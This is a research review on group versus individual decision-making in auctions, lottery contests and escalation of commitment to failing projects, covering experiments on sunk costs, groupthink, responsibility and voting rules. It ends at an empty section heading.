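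Bidders in this kind of auction risk the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the value tends to win and so pays too much. Cox and Hayne (2002), in *Barking Up the Right Tree*, studied it with five-person groups and with individuals, in sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder won and paid its bid. The item was worth the same to everybody, and each estimate was within 1,800 experimental dollars of the true value. To avoid an expected loss, a bidder with one estimate therefore had to bid at least 900 below it against two rivals and at least 1,350 below it against six.

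Experienced groups did about as well as experienced individuals when all five members had the same single estimate. Groups did worse when each member had a different estimate, even though they had more information. In markets with three bidders, these groups bid significantly too much, while individuals holding the same five estimates did not. In markets with seven bidders, both groups and individuals bid too much. Cox and Hayne call this a surprising "curse of information" but have no firm explanation for it. One possibility is that five different estimates make the right strategy harder to see and lead members to argue about it more.

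Their paper also gives a formula from social psychology that helps to make sense of the mixed results. Suppose that a share p of people can see the right answer, and that anyone who sees it can convince the rest. A group of K people then gets it right with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If 30 per cent of people would spot the trap alone, a group of five would spot it 83 per cent of the time, provided that one member who sees it can convince the rest. If the right answer doesn't convince people and the group follows its majority, the figure falls to 16 per cent, which is worse than one person alone. So we should expect teams to do well where a member can say "if we both keep going, we both lose" and everyone immediately agrees, and badly where the trap depends on a subtle point about the statistics of estimates.

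*Teams and individuals in standard auction formats* (Karmeliuk, Kocher and Schmidt, 2022) studied bidders who knew exactly what the item was worth to them, so there was no winner's curse to avoid. In auctions where the highest bidder paid its own bid, teams overbid less than individuals. In auctions where the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, teams came closer to the best strategy, which is to bid one's true value. When the price rose openly, as in the licence experiment, teams and individuals did not differ. Karmeliuk and colleagues found evidence that the teams' advantage came from better reasoning. Their results also suggest that the teams of Sutter and colleagues overpaid because they were unsure what the licence was worth, rather than because rising prices make teams reckless.

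### Groups whose members each decide what to give

In a contribution group, unlike in a unitary team, members can leave the spending to each other, and a selfish member would. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, using lottery contests at the University of Nottingham between two individuals, between two groups of four, and between one individual and one group of four. The opponents stayed the same for 20 rounds. In every round, each person received 1,000 points and chose how many to spend on the contest. Each member of the winning side received another 1,000 points, even if they had spent nothing. Group members couldn't talk, and they saw one another's spending only afterwards.

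In theory, group size should not affect a side's total spending. When a member of a four-person group spends one more point, the group's chance of winning rises slightly, and that member's expected winnings rise by 1,000 points times the increase. The other three members gain just as much, but a selfish member ignores their gains. That member therefore faces the same calculation as someone playing alone for 1,000 points, so each side should spend 250 points in total, whether it has one member or four.

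People playing alone spent 498 points a round on average, about twice the equilibrium, and groups spent 1,035, about four times the equilibrium. When one person competed against a group, the group spent more than twice as much as the person.

People usually cite this result to show that groups overspend more than individuals, but that conclusion depends heavily on the benchmark. Each of a group's four members stood to win 1,000 points, so the prize was worth 4,000 points to the group. If both groups had tried to maximize their members' total earnings, each would have spent a quarter of that, or 1,000 points, in equilibrium. The groups spent almost exactly that much, and each member put in only about 259 points, roughly half as much as a person playing alone. So the groups overspent compared with the equilibrium for four self-interested members, but not compared with the equilibrium for groups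 maximizing their total earnings. As in any lottery contest, both groups would still have been better off if both had spent less.

*Overbidding in contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025) used almost the same design online with groups of three. The selfish equilibrium was again 250, and two groups acting as single bodies would have spent 750 each, but the groups spent 1,371 on average. In another version, the two groups divided the prize in proportion to their spending, so neither side won or lost outright, and they spent even more, 1,466. The thrill of winning a draw therefore can't be the whole reason for the overspending, although members may still have enjoyed getting the larger share.

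The table compares average spending in these lottery contests with the two yardsticks. The yardsticks are the same for individuals and unitary teams, because the decision-maker takes every gain from the spending into account.

| Who was spending | Multiple of the selfish equilibrium | Multiple of what a side acting as one body would spend |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals (Bruner and colleagues) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
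| Teams of two (Bruner and colleagues) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Individuals (Abbink and colleagues) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Groups of four (Abbink and colleagues) | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Groups of four with punishment (Abbink and colleagues) | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Groups of three (Sylwestrzak) | 5.5 | 1.8 |

The Nottingham groups started with high spending and cut it as the experiment went on, which is the reverse of escalation. They cut it by more than the individuals did. In the last five rounds, groups facing groups spent 642 points and individuals facing individuals spent 448. That gap is no longer statistically significant, but with only eight pairs of groups and 14 pairs of individuals, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

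For every extra 100 points that a group spent in one round, it tended to spend 75 more in the next, after allowing for the general decline and for the rival's spending. The figure for individuals was 41. This does not necessarily mean that groups became committed to their own past spending, because each round was a fresh contest with a fresh 1,000 points, and groups that contain big spenders will spend a lot every time. Some members did behave like activists. The top contributors in the first five rounds still spent 2.3 times as much in the last five as the members who had ranked lowest at the start.

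### Punishing those who hold back

Abbink and colleagues also ran a version of the group contest in which members could punish teammates after seeing what everyone had spent. Taking 3 points from a teammate cost the punisher 1 point. In theory nobody should punish, because it costs points and cannot change what has already been spent.

Members punished one another in every round. Those who spent less than their teammates lost the most points, and the biggest spenders did most of the punishing. Spending more than the others brought no extra punishment, so members were only under pressure to spend more. In the last five rounds, groups spent an average of 1,530 points on the contest, against 642 without punishment, and there was no sign of the earlier decline. The differences between members shrank too. The lowest contributor in a group ended up spending 52 per cent as much as the highest, compared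 with 12 per cent without punishment.

Each group used up about 2,170 points a round, including the points its members lost by punishing and being punished. A group with an even chance of winning 4,000 could expect to win 2,000, so the groups lost points on average by taking part. Both groups would have been better off if everybody had kept their points.

The pressure to spend came from inside the group. In experiments on public goods, where members' contributions benefit everyone, the same kind of punishment usually makes people better off because it stops free-riding. In a contest, a member who refuses to spend lets the team down but also keeps the two sides from wasting more of the prize. The punishers in Nottingham acted as if they saw only the harm to their team. Someone who argues for stopping in a real contest could face the same treatment, although a few anonymous deductions in a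 laboratory are weak evidence about how colleagues or allies behave.

### Why groups spend more

Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, reviewed experiments on contests between groups. Groups spent more than the equilibrium amount in almost all of them, and in some cases up to five times as much. Individuals also overspend, by a median of 72 per cent across 30 experiments, but Sheremeta doubts that individual competitiveness explains all of the excess in groups.

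Generosity within the group is a second explanation. In many experiments people give more to a common pot than self-interest would suggest, and they have no reason to stop when the pot funds a contest with another group. The Nottingham groups fit this explanation well, since on average they spent about as much as they would have if each member had cared equally about all four members' payoffs. Sheremeta's review also describes a field experiment by Ido Erev and colleagues in an orange grove. Workers picked 35 per cent more fruit when their group was competing with another for a bonus, and their output tended to rise over time, while it fell among workers who shared their group's pay. The extra effort was useful in the grove, but in a lottery contest it would be wasted.

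A third explanation adds hostility towards outsiders. Evolutionary biologists use the term "parochial altruism" for generosity to one's own side combined with a willingness to harm the other. Sheremeta judges the evidence mixed, because most studies find the generosity but fewer find the hostility.

Social psychologists make a broader claim about rivalry, called the discontinuity effect, that groups dealing with groups act more competitively and selfishly than individuals dealing with individuals. Wildschut and colleagues pooled the research on it in a 2003 meta-analysis, *Beyond the group mind*. Much of the evidence on competition between teams comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. Sutter and colleagues cite this work when they predict that teams will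 bid aggressively, and note that several motives could produce the same behaviour.

The finding that groups compete harder in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show whether they will bid more or less in contests. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the competitive choice also pays best, so a team might choose it to beat the other side or because it has worked out its own interest more carefully. In a lottery contest or a dollar auction, a team that wants to win will bid more, while one that wants money will bid less. The lower bids in Bari fit a team that wants money, and the licence auctions fit a team that wants to win.

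### Choosing to start the fight

The experiments above put people into a contest and measured how much they spent. In *Do groups fight more?*, Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) let 368 students at Wuhan University choose whether to have a contest. In each of 24 rounds, each side chose between a lottery contest, worth 50 tokens per person in equilibrium, and a safe payment of 52 tokens per person. If the two sides chose differently, a coin toss decided for both. Some students played alone and others in pairs. The members of a pair split the cost and the prize equally and agreed on one bid by chat, so they were unitary teams. The prize was twice as large for pairs, so each member had the same money at stake as a person playing alone.

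| Who chose | Opponent | Share choosing the contest |
|---|---|---|
| One person | One person | 55% |
| Pair with a new partner each round | Pair | 56% |
| Pair allowed to stay together | Pair | 63% |
| Pair | One person | 71% |
| One person | Pair | 42% |

Randomly formed pairs were about as willing to fight as individuals. In the second half of the experiment they were, if anything, slightly less willing, and the difference came from people whose pairs had chatted for a long time before agreeing on a bid. The difficulty of reaching agreement seems to have discouraged fighting. Pairs that had chosen to stay together fought more often, but they are a selected sample, since pairs that agree easily or enjoy fighting are more likely to stay together.

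The largest differences appeared when the sides were unequal. Pairs facing one person tended to overestimate their chance of winning, and many of the people facing a pair underestimated theirs, although each side won about half the time. These beliefs accounted for only part of the gap, so Ke and colleagues speculate that people may also enjoy fighting in a group more, or mind it less, when the opponent is alone.

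Players in every version of the contest spent an average of 75 to 83 tokens each, instead of 50, and took home only 20 to 34. Those who chose to fight therefore ended up with at least 18 tokens less than the safe payment. Pairs and individuals did this to a similar degree. Among these students, groups fought more than individuals only when the group had stayed together by choice or outnumbered its opponent.

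### Who pays, who talks and whom they face

Much of the gap between unitary teams and contribution groups comes from who pays. When a pair in Wuhan raised its bid by 10 tokens, each member paid 5, and neither could raise the bid at the other's expense or leave the other to pay. A member of a Nottingham group could do either. Under standard theory, free-riding should hold spending down, but enough members paid for the others' benefit that spending went up, and the punishment option then led many of the rest to do the same.

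The size of the prize differs too. Experimenters usually hold the prize per person constant, so a larger group plays for more money in total. This fits a war or an election, where everyone on the winning side enjoys the result, better than it fits a company bidding on a contract, which is worth the same however many people sit on the bid committee. If four members split a fixed prize of 1,000 points equally, each could win only 250, and selfish members would together spend a quarter as much as one person playing for the whole prize.

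Whether talking helps depends on what people talk about. The teams of Sheremeta and Zhang lowered their bids through discussion, whereas those of Sutter and colleagues talked about winning and overpaid. Members of the Nottingham groups could only punish, and had no way to suggest that everyone spend less. Zhang (2016), in *Communication in Asymmetric Group Competition over Public Goods*, let members of two unequal contribution groups talk before they chose their spending. Without talking, the larger group coordinated so badly that it won only half the time. Talking improved its coordination, but a better-coordinated group is a stronger contestant and doesn't necessarily waste less.

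Who the opponent is seems to affect people's decision to fight more than how much they spend. In Nottingham, both individuals and groups spent about the same against a group as against an individual. Contestants reacted to how much an individual opponent had spent in the previous round, but hardly reacted to how much a group had spent. This suggests that people spent heavily because they were in a group, not because they were responding to another group's aggression.

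### Teams in a war of attrition

None of these experiments used a war of attrition, which is a serious gap for studying escalation. In a lottery contest each side spends once per round, so no one can spend more to try to rescue earlier spending within a round. In the licence auctions the price kept rising, but a bidder who left paid nothing. Only the dollar auction in Bari had costs that rose for both sides as bidding continued, and it involved small teams and a prize of one euro.

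In theory, a unitary team should hold out for as long as an individual. The rate at which a side should quit depends only on the ratio of the cost of one more period to the value of the prize, and two partners who split both equally face the same ratio as one person. Any difference would have to come from how the partners reason and talk. The Bari result suggests that they would quit sooner, while the licence auctions suggest that they would stay longer, at least when they are unsure what the prize is worth.

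Contribution groups are harder to predict. If a group can stay in the contest as long as any one member keeps paying, each member would prefer to stop while someone else pays, and a group of selfish people would not outlast one person. The Nottingham results make this prediction look doubtful, since members there kept paying for each other and punished those who didn't. But they played separate rounds, with a new allowance each time. Hörisch and Kirchkamp found that individuals who watched their costs mount gave up slightly sooner than those who had fixed a limit in advance. Groups might also give up sooner, or their members might find it harder to be the first to suggest stopping.

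## Individuals and groups deciding whether to continue a failing project

In a contest, a team has to consider its rival's next move as well as its own spending. Many failing projects have no significant rival, so the people in charge only need to decide whether more money would help. Since the 1980s, psychologists have given the same case of a failing project to individuals and small groups and compared their decisions. In several of these experiments the groups invested more than the individuals, in others the two behaved much alike, and in one pair of experiments the groups did better.

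### The same case, alone and together

*Escalation in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) is an early comparison of individuals and groups. Its 183 participants played a role in a business case like Staw's, some alone and some in groups. Some had made the earlier funding decision, which then turned out badly, and the rest inherited it. Both individuals and groups put more money into the original choice when they had made it themselves than when they had inherited it. Groups did not differ reliably from individuals.

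Measuring escalation requires comparing participants who made the earlier decision with participants who inherited it, because a group can spend more on a failing division without escalating more. Suppose that, out of $20 million, individuals give the division $9 million if they made the earlier decision and $7 million if they inherited it, while groups give $11 million if they made it and $10 million if they inherited it. The groups spend more in both conditions, perhaps because talking makes them more optimistic about the division. But having made the earlier decision adds $2 million to what individuals spend and only $1 million to what groups spend, so the individuals escalate more, although a comparison of only the responsible participants would suggest that the groups do.

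Rutledge (1994), in *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing*, found that groups that discuss a decision together also escalate when they are responsible for the earlier investment. He also varied whether the information emphasized gains or losses. In the machine example, a report could describe stopping now as saving the $6 million not yet spent or as losing the $8 million already spent. Both descriptions are true, but the second makes stopping feel worse. The framing affected the groups' decisions, and it may also have changed how much their responsibility mattered. According to Rice, Rutledge thought that a positive frame could reduce the effect of responsibility, and that a negative one could lead a group to escalate even when it wasn't responsible. The study can't show whether groups are more prone to escalation than individuals.

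In 1993 Glen Whyte, a management researcher in Toronto, compared individuals and groups using six written scenarios. He relied on prospect theory rather than self-justification, and he expected discussion to strengthen whatever most members already favoured. He found that individuals tended to continue failing projects and that this tendency was stronger in groups.

Whyte cited Lyndon Johnson, who expanded a war in Vietnam that his predecessors had begun, as an example of escalation by someone who had not made the first decision. Rice objects that a newcomer may quickly become responsible too. Politicians often win office by promising to fix the problems they inherit, and anyone who puts in more money then has their own investment to defend. The objection applies better to a series of decisions than to a single written scenario, where the newcomer chooses only once.

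### When one member sees the mistake

Groups should have an advantage over individuals if one member who spots an error can convince the others. *Investment Decisions by Individuals and Groups in 'Sunk Cost' Situations* (Smith, Tindale and Steiner, 1998) tested this by giving individuals and groups investment problems in which a lot of money had already gone into a failing venture and abandoning it made more economic sense. The study also varied whether people would have to justify their decision to a superior. Both individuals and groups showed the sunk cost effect.

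Smith and colleagues then looked at how the groups turned their members' opinions into a joint decision. Majorities who favoured the mistaken choice had more influence than minorities who favoured the rational one. The formula in Cox and Hayne's paper on auctions is based on a very different assumption, that anyone who sees the right answer can convince the rest.

The reason may be that the mistaken argument sounds sensible. Smith and colleagues concluded that group decisions reflected two competing ways of understanding the task, one based on sunk costs and the other on economic rationality. "We can't let all that money go to waste" is a rule people learn as children, usually about food. The case for ignoring past spending is less familiar, and a member who makes it may seem not to care about the waste. Group members can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but to accept this argument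 they have to change their idea of what the question is.

A large majority of people can also favour the wrong option before a group discusses the problem. In the best-known problem, which Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer published in 1985, a company has spent 90 per cent of its budget on a plane that radar can't detect when a rival starts selling a better one. About 85 per cent of people chose to finish the plane, compared with 17 per cent of those who read a version with no earlier spending. If three people from the first group vote their own opinions, a majority will choose to finish the plane about 94 per cent of the time. The group would therefore make the error more often than individuals do, even though nobody had become more irrational.

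So groups can also amplify good judgement. If most members want to cut back, discussion may lead them to stop altogether. Rice cites the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro, who thinks groups generally strengthen individual escalation but accepts that this "cautious shift" can happen.

In a 2003 conference paper that Rice describes, Nowakowski and colleagues argued that groups respond mainly to how close a project is to completion. They argued that people mistake this for a sunk cost effect because spending and completion usually rise together. Rice doubts their conclusion, since both could affect groups at once. The distinction matters because a nearly complete project is often worth finishing.

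### Groups that decide again and again

Groups may need more than one decision before they escalate more than individuals do. In *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups*, Seibert and Goltz (2001) asked individuals and three-person groups to make a series of decisions in a modified version of Staw's case. As they predicted, groups gave more to the failing course than individuals did, but only after several rounds. This could explain why Bazerman and colleagues found no reliable difference in 1984.

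Seibert and Goltz based their prediction on the choice shift, the tendency for a group to reach a more extreme decision than its members' average opinion beforehand. A small shift can build up over repeated decisions. Suppose that in each round, discussion leads a group to add $500,000 more than its members would have added alone, and that everyone starts from their previous allocation. The gap would grow from $500,000 after one round, which a modest experiment would probably miss, to $3 million after six.

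Groups might waste more money than individuals because their enthusiasm grows, or because they fail to react and carry on as before while individuals cut back. People who decide alone often lose faith slowly, as the students in Jackson and colleagues' radar experiment did.

The psychologist Donald Hantula reports a similar result in *Decision Making in Uncertain Times*, an interview published by the management consultancy Aubrey Daniels International. He and his colleagues studied business students, some of whom had worked together in classes. Escalation persisted more when the students decided in groups than when they decided individually, and the groups' cohesiveness made no difference. Escalation was also greater when members' own choices were further from the group's decision.

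Hantula treats this distance as a measure of conflict, which would suggest that disagreement leads to escalation. But the correlation could have a simpler explanation. If some groups go well beyond what their members would do alone, those groups will both escalate more and end up further from their members' private choices, even if disagreement has no effect.

*A Study of Decision Commitment and Strategy*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, tested the hypothesis that commitment would grow if social factors were present and fade if they were not. Groups made a series of decisions and suffered heavy losses after each one. The results did not directly support this or any of the other hypotheses, although the participants' strategies seemed to become fixed about halfway through. Dissertations whose hypotheses are not supported are less likely to become journal articles, so there may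 be more results like this than the published record shows.

### Teams that did better

Companies that develop new products usually review each project at several points, where managers can end it or pay for the next stage. In *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (Schmidt, 1996), 285 business people from executive MBA programmes made these decisions alone, at three stages of a fictional product that was doing badly. They all received the same forecasts. People were generally more willing to continue if they had started the project themselves or if the product was very innovative. Their commitment generally fell from stage to stage, but the effect of having started the project did not fade.

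Schmidt, Montoya-Weiss and Massey (2001) then added teams to this kind of task in *New Product Development Decision-Making Effectiveness*, which reports two experiments with 411 people in total. The first compared individuals with teams that met face to face. The second added virtual teams, whose members were in different places and exchanged messages through shared software without having to be online at the same time. Teams made more effective decisions than individuals, and virtual teams made the most effective ones.

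Schmidt and colleagues' result is the clearest in favour of groups, and it is a little surprising that the virtual teams did best. Written messages may help because members can think before they answer and don't have to contradict a colleague in person. A team that exchanges messages over a longer period may also spend more time on the problem. The study compared complete ways of working, so it is hard to tell which feature helped.

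The task may also suit teams, because participants had to interpret forecasts and several people can notice more in a forecast than one. Staw's case gives much vaguer information about the future, so a careful group member has less to find.

Having more information doesn't help a group if its members never mention it. *Information distribution, utilization, and decisions by new product development teams* describes four studies of this problem. In the first, team members used the information they all had, neglected critical information only one of them had, and made worse decisions about continuing a product as a result.

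Suppose three managers all know the same four encouraging facts about a product, and each also knows two discouraging facts that nobody else knows. Each arrives at the meeting in favour of continuing, because each knows more good facts than bad. If they pooled everything, they would have four good facts and six bad ones, and they would stop. But if they mostly discuss the four facts they share, they will leave more confident than before. This mistake involves no sunk cost or need for self-justification. It can also make a team abandon a good product because the bad news was what everybody knew.

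### Sharing the responsibility

The idea that people feel less responsible for decisions made in groups is older than the research on escalation. Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1963), in *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, had male college students choose how much risk to take on problems for which they could win or lose real money. The students took greater risks when they had to discuss the choice and agree on it as a group. Wallach and colleagues concluded that each member felt less responsible for a possible failure because the others shared the responsibility.

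Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about how shared responsibility affects escalation. Whyte argued that it should reduce escalation, since no single member has to prove that the first decision was right. Bazerman and colleagues argued that it should increase escalation, because nobody expects to take the blame if the next investment also fails. Rice noticed the contradiction and thought it deserved more investigation.

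The two arguments are compatible because Whyte's is about blame for the original investment, and that of Bazerman and colleagues is about blame for the next one. If a manager working alone felt 10 units of discomfort about admitting that the project was a mistake and 7 units of fear about wasting more money, the manager would continue. In a group of five that shared both feelings equally, each member would have 2 units of discomfort and 1.4 of fear. Each would still lean towards continuing, but only by 0.6, so a modest concern for the company's money would be enough to change a member's mind. A lone manager with 7 units of discomfort and 10 of fear would stop. In a group of five, each member would have 1.4 and 2, and would want to continue if the project also brought a perk worth 1 unit, such as interesting work.

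On this account, being in a group weakens both kinds of blame and gives members' other concerns more influence on the decision. Whether they then stop the project depends on what those concerns are, so we should not expect sharing responsibility to have the same effect in every case.

Whyte tested the first argument in a 1991 paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility*, and found that people were less likely to escalate their commitment to a failing decision made by a group they belonged to than to one they had made alone. This is compatible with his 1993 finding that groups amplify escalation, because the group made the first decision in the 1991 experiment, while groups decided whether to continue in the 1993 one. A company that wants less escalation might therefore do best to let a committee start projects and one person decide when to end them, although two sets of written scenarios are weak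 evidence for this.

Rice points out that Whyte did not consider how each member had felt about the original decision. Someone who argued for the project in the meeting may feel as responsible as if they had decided alone, while someone the majority overruled may be glad to see it fail. If so, responsibility is spread unevenly through the group, and the members with the most to justify probably talk most about the project afterwards.

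Group size should matter too. If members share responsibility equally, adding a second person cuts each person's share from 100 to 50 per cent, while adding a seventh cuts it only from about 17 to 14. The psychologist Bibb Latané's theory of social impact likewise predicts that each added person makes less difference than the one before. So a pair should feel most of the effect, and doubling a board from six to twelve should add little.

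The most recent evidence comes from *The Impact of Group Dynamics on Escalating Commitment*, a set of three experiments presented at a conference in November 2025. Being in a larger team reduced members' psychological commitment to the project. This supports the first half of Whyte's argument, that people in groups feel less attached to what they started. But it doesn't mean that larger teams spend less, because members who care little about a project may not care enough to stop it.

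The 2025 experiments also found that differences between men and women affected funding decisions and perceptions of the project's success. Rice describes an older result from Teger, in which men escalated more than women when acting alone but less than women in groups. Joel Brockner and Jeffrey Rubin, who reviewed Teger's work in 1985, suggested that being in a group frees people from behaving as others expect of their sex. If they are right, an experiment with mostly male participants could find that groups escalate less than individuals, and one with mostly female participants could find the reverse.

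### Identifying with the group

People may also continue because the project belongs to a group that is part of how they see themselves. Psychologists call this part of the self a social identity. Giving up on the project then feels like giving up on the group, and defending it is a way of being loyal, even for members who had no part in the original decision.

In 1996, Beth Dietz-Uhler studied how a group's shared identity affects escalation. Her participants acted as a town council that had to decide whether to keep funding a playground project as problems mounted. Groups with a stronger shared identity were more committed to the project.

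In *Sticking to our guns*, Haslam, Jetten, Webley and colleagues (2006) ran two experiments on a project that met increasing difficulties over three phases. They led some participants to think of themselves as group members and others as individuals. Those who thought of themselves as group members stayed committed through all three phases, both in their attitudes and in the money they gave, while the others lost faith and gave less.

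Haslam and colleagues changed how people thought of themselves, so their study provides some of the best evidence for a specific cause. A simple comparison between groups and individuals is weaker evidence because the two also differ in how much they talk, how much they know and how they reach a decision. But the groups in this study sustained their commitment rather than increased it. Standing by a difficult project can be admirable, and whether the participants were wrong to do so depends on the project's prospects.

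Friendship has a less clear effect than identification. In *Cohesion and respect*, Thompson, Kray and Lind (1998) compared groups of long-time friends with groups of strangers, and had people in authority treat some groups with respect and others without it. Groups of friends who were not treated with respect escalated most. One interpretation is that close groups that feel slighted continue a failing project to prove themselves, while friends who are treated with respect have less reason to. Hantula's finding that cohesion made no difference fits this, since his students had worked together but presumably had no grievance.

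Thompson and colleagues also measured how strongly people identified with their group before and after the task. Identity based on cohesion and identity based on respect both rose after the escalation task, but fell sharply after a task that set members' own interests against the group's. Working through a losing project together may therefore bring people closer, which would make it harder to decide to stop the next time. This process may continue for years in a project team, whereas an experiment ends after an hour or so.

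### Groupthink

The most popular explanation for bad group decisions is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1972 after studying American foreign-policy disasters. In groupthink, members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop looking realistically at the alternatives. Janis thought this required both a cohesive group and other weaknesses, such as isolation from outside experts, a leader who pushes a preferred answer, or no agreed method for making decisions.

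Groupthink could clearly contribute to escalation, because members who want to agree will probably agree on the plan they already have. But the theory has weaknesses, which Rice reviews at length. Some experimenters found that cohesion was not critical, or that a group's members could be close to their leader without being close to each other. The political scientist Paul 't Hart saw a risk of circular reasoning, in which a writer infers groupthink from a policy's failure and then uses groupthink to explain the failure. Philip Tetlock argued that Janis had not explained how he chose his evidence.

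Janis's less famous work on stress may be more useful here. He argued that people who receive bad news first ask whether carrying on is seriously risky. If the losses come slowly, they feel little stress and continue without much thought. If both continuing and changing look dangerous and they see no hope of a better solution, they avoid thinking about the problem, which can also lead them to continue. He mostly wrote about individuals, but a committee could also continue without much thought when a project goes slightly over budget every month.

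### How strong the evidence is

The table summarises the experiments. Three of the rows compare groups with each other or measure something other than spending, so they cannot settle whether groups or individuals escalate more.

| Experiment | What people decided | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Bazerman and colleagues (1984) | Funding for a division after an earlier choice | No reliable difference |
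| Whyte (1993) | Six written scenarios | Groups escalated more |
| Rutledge | Further investment in a project | Groups only; responsible groups escalated |
| Smith and colleagues | Investments with large sunk costs | Both showed the sunk cost effect |
| Thompson and colleagues | An escalation problem | Groups only; friends denied respect escalated most |
| Seibert and Goltz | Repeated funding decisions | Groups of three gave more, after several rounds |
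| Schmidt and colleagues | Whether to continue a new product | Teams decided better, virtual teams best |
| Hantula, in the interview by Aubrey Daniels International | A failing course of action | Groups escalated longer |
| *The Impact of Group Dynamics on Escalating Commitment* | Project funding, in teams of different sizes | Members of larger teams felt less committed |

Counting the rows would favour the view that groups escalate more than individuals, but the rows don't deserve equal weight. The result for Hantula's students comes from an interview, and the 2025 results come from a short conference summary. In a case as vague as Staw's, a group may give more money to a failing division because discussion made its members too optimistic about the division's prospects. That is an error, but sunk costs didn't necessarily cause it.

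Small samples are another problem. A group of three makes one decision, so 90 people in groups provide only 30 observations. If groups and individuals differed by 0.41 standard deviations, the size of the responsibility effect in the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, an experimenter would need about 95 individuals and 95 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three members per group, that is roughly 380 people.

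That only tests whether groups spend more. To find out whether they escalate more, the experimenter has to test whether responsibility increases a group's spending more than an individual's. If the effect of responsibility is 0.41 standard deviations for individuals and twice that for groups, the experiment needs about 190 individuals or groups in each of its four conditions, or about 1,500 people in total. Groups tend to vary less than individuals, so the experiment might need fewer people, but it would still need far more than the 183 who took part in 1984. The lack of a reliable difference that year is therefore weak evidence that groups and individuals are alike.

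Most participants were students deciding about someone else's imaginary money. They had no fear of losing their own savings, and the experiments left out the salaries, friendships and careers that make it hard to stop a real project. The business people in Schmidt's dissertation are a partial exception, but they decided alone about a fictional product. A group that meets for an hour also has no history to defend except the one in its instructions.

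A theoretical model suggests that a committee's make-up could strongly affect whether it stops escalating. Esade's *What game theory can tell us about group decision-making* summarises work by Ignacio Duran and two colleagues on a committee in which most members, but not all, want what is best for the organisation. Members repeatedly receive private information, send messages to one another and vote by majority. When the loyal majority is so thin that each of its members can change the result, a committee that has started to escalate never stops, even though most of its members mean well. The committee is idealised, so experiments may not produce the same result.

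On balance, these experiments give little support to the hope that groups will correct their members' tendency to escalate. Groups seem to do better when the evidence against a project is clear and members have time to share it, and worse when most members already want to continue, decide repeatedly, or see the project as their own. This judgement rests on scattered and mostly old results, and a few large experiments with real money could overturn it.

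None of these cases had a rival who also paid. People deciding about a failing product might learn that a competitor had a better one, but the competitor did not respond to their spending, and they could not hope it would give up first. In the Bari dollar auction, where a rival did respond, teams bid less than individuals, so the results from failing projects may not carry over to a race.

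## How voting rules change a group's decision to stop

Discussing a failing project can change what a group's members think of it, and the rule for combining their votes can change the group's decision even when nobody changes their mind.

### The same opinions under different rules

Suppose five committee members vote on whether to continue a project, and each independently favours continuing with probability 0.6. Under majority rule, the group continues if three, four or five members vote to continue. The chances of those results are 34.6, 25.9 and 7.8 per cent, so the group continues 68 per cent of the time.

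If the project goes on unless all five members agree to stop, the group continues 99 per cent of the time, because the chance that all five vote to stop is 0.4⁵, or 1 per cent. If all five must agree to continue, the chance of continuing is 0.6⁵, or 8 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for members who each favour continuing with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6.

| How the group decides | Group continues if each member's probability is 0.6 | Group continues if each member's probability is 0.4 |
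|---|---|---|
| One member decides alone | 60% | 40% |
| Majority | 68% | 32% |
| All five must agree to stop | 99% | 92% |
| All five must agree to continue | 8% | 1% |

Majority voting amplifies whichever way the members already lean, and more so in larger groups. If each of eleven members independently has a 60 per cent chance of voting to continue, the majority will vote to continue about 75 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 25 per cent. A unanimity rule favours whatever happens by default when members disagree. If the default is to continue, the group will nearly always continue, even when most of its members want to stop.

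The gap between voting rules grows when a group reviews a project several times. Suppose each of five members independently forms a fresh opinion at each of four reviews, with a 0.6 probability of favouring continuing each time. One person deciding alone would continue the project through all four reviews 13 per cent of the time, and a majority vote would continue it 22 per cent of the time. If stopping required unanimity, the group would continue 96 per cent of the time.

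These figures hold only if members decide independently, but colleagues who read the same reports do not. If all five share one opinion half the time and decide independently otherwise, the group that needs unanimity to stop continues 79 per cent of the time rather than 99. If members always agree, the voting rule makes no difference.

### Truth wins and majority wins

Many groups never vote, or vote only after one side has given way, so psychologists also describe the informal process that leads from members' first opinions to a joint decision. Cox and Hayne's formula describes a "truth wins" process, in which one member who sees the right answer can convince the rest. In a "majority wins" process, the larger side wins, whether it is right or wrong. If stopping is the right answer, truth wins has the same effect as requiring all five members to agree to continue, and the group in the example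 continues only 8 per cent of the time.

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, explain when to expect each process. The truth wins only when the members share a standard of correctness and have enough information to find the answer, and when one member has the time, skill and motivation to demonstrate it to others who can recognise it. Arithmetic problems usually meet these conditions. Without an agreed standard, people tend to treat the majority's opinion as the best available evidence, so the majority wins. Kerr and colleagues also describe groups that are about equally likely to choose any option with at least one supporter, perhaps because the members care little about the choice or want to avoid a quarrel. Such a group would continue the project 53 per cent of the time.

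The shared standard can be wrong. Kerr and colleagues give the example of Galileo's inquisitors, who all assumed that everything revolved around the earth, so Jupiter's moons did not persuade them. A committee whose members all believe that stopping wastes the money already spent is in a similar position. Such a shared belief would explain why, in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, two members who wanted to continue a failing project could often persuade three who did not.

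Giving reasons for a better answer helps others adopt it. In *Does communicating within a team influence individuals' reasoning and decisions?*, Arad, Grubiak and Penczynski (2022) asked students to guess the colours of five cards drawn from a pack of 100. Green was the most common colour, with 36 cards, so the best strategy was to guess green every time. Many students instead varied their guesses to match the mix of colours in the pack. Students improved little when they saw only a partner's suggested guesses, but improved clearly when they also read the partner's written reasons. A member who thinks a project should end may therefore achieve more by showing the calculations than by voting against it.

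### Why neither groups nor individuals are generally more biased

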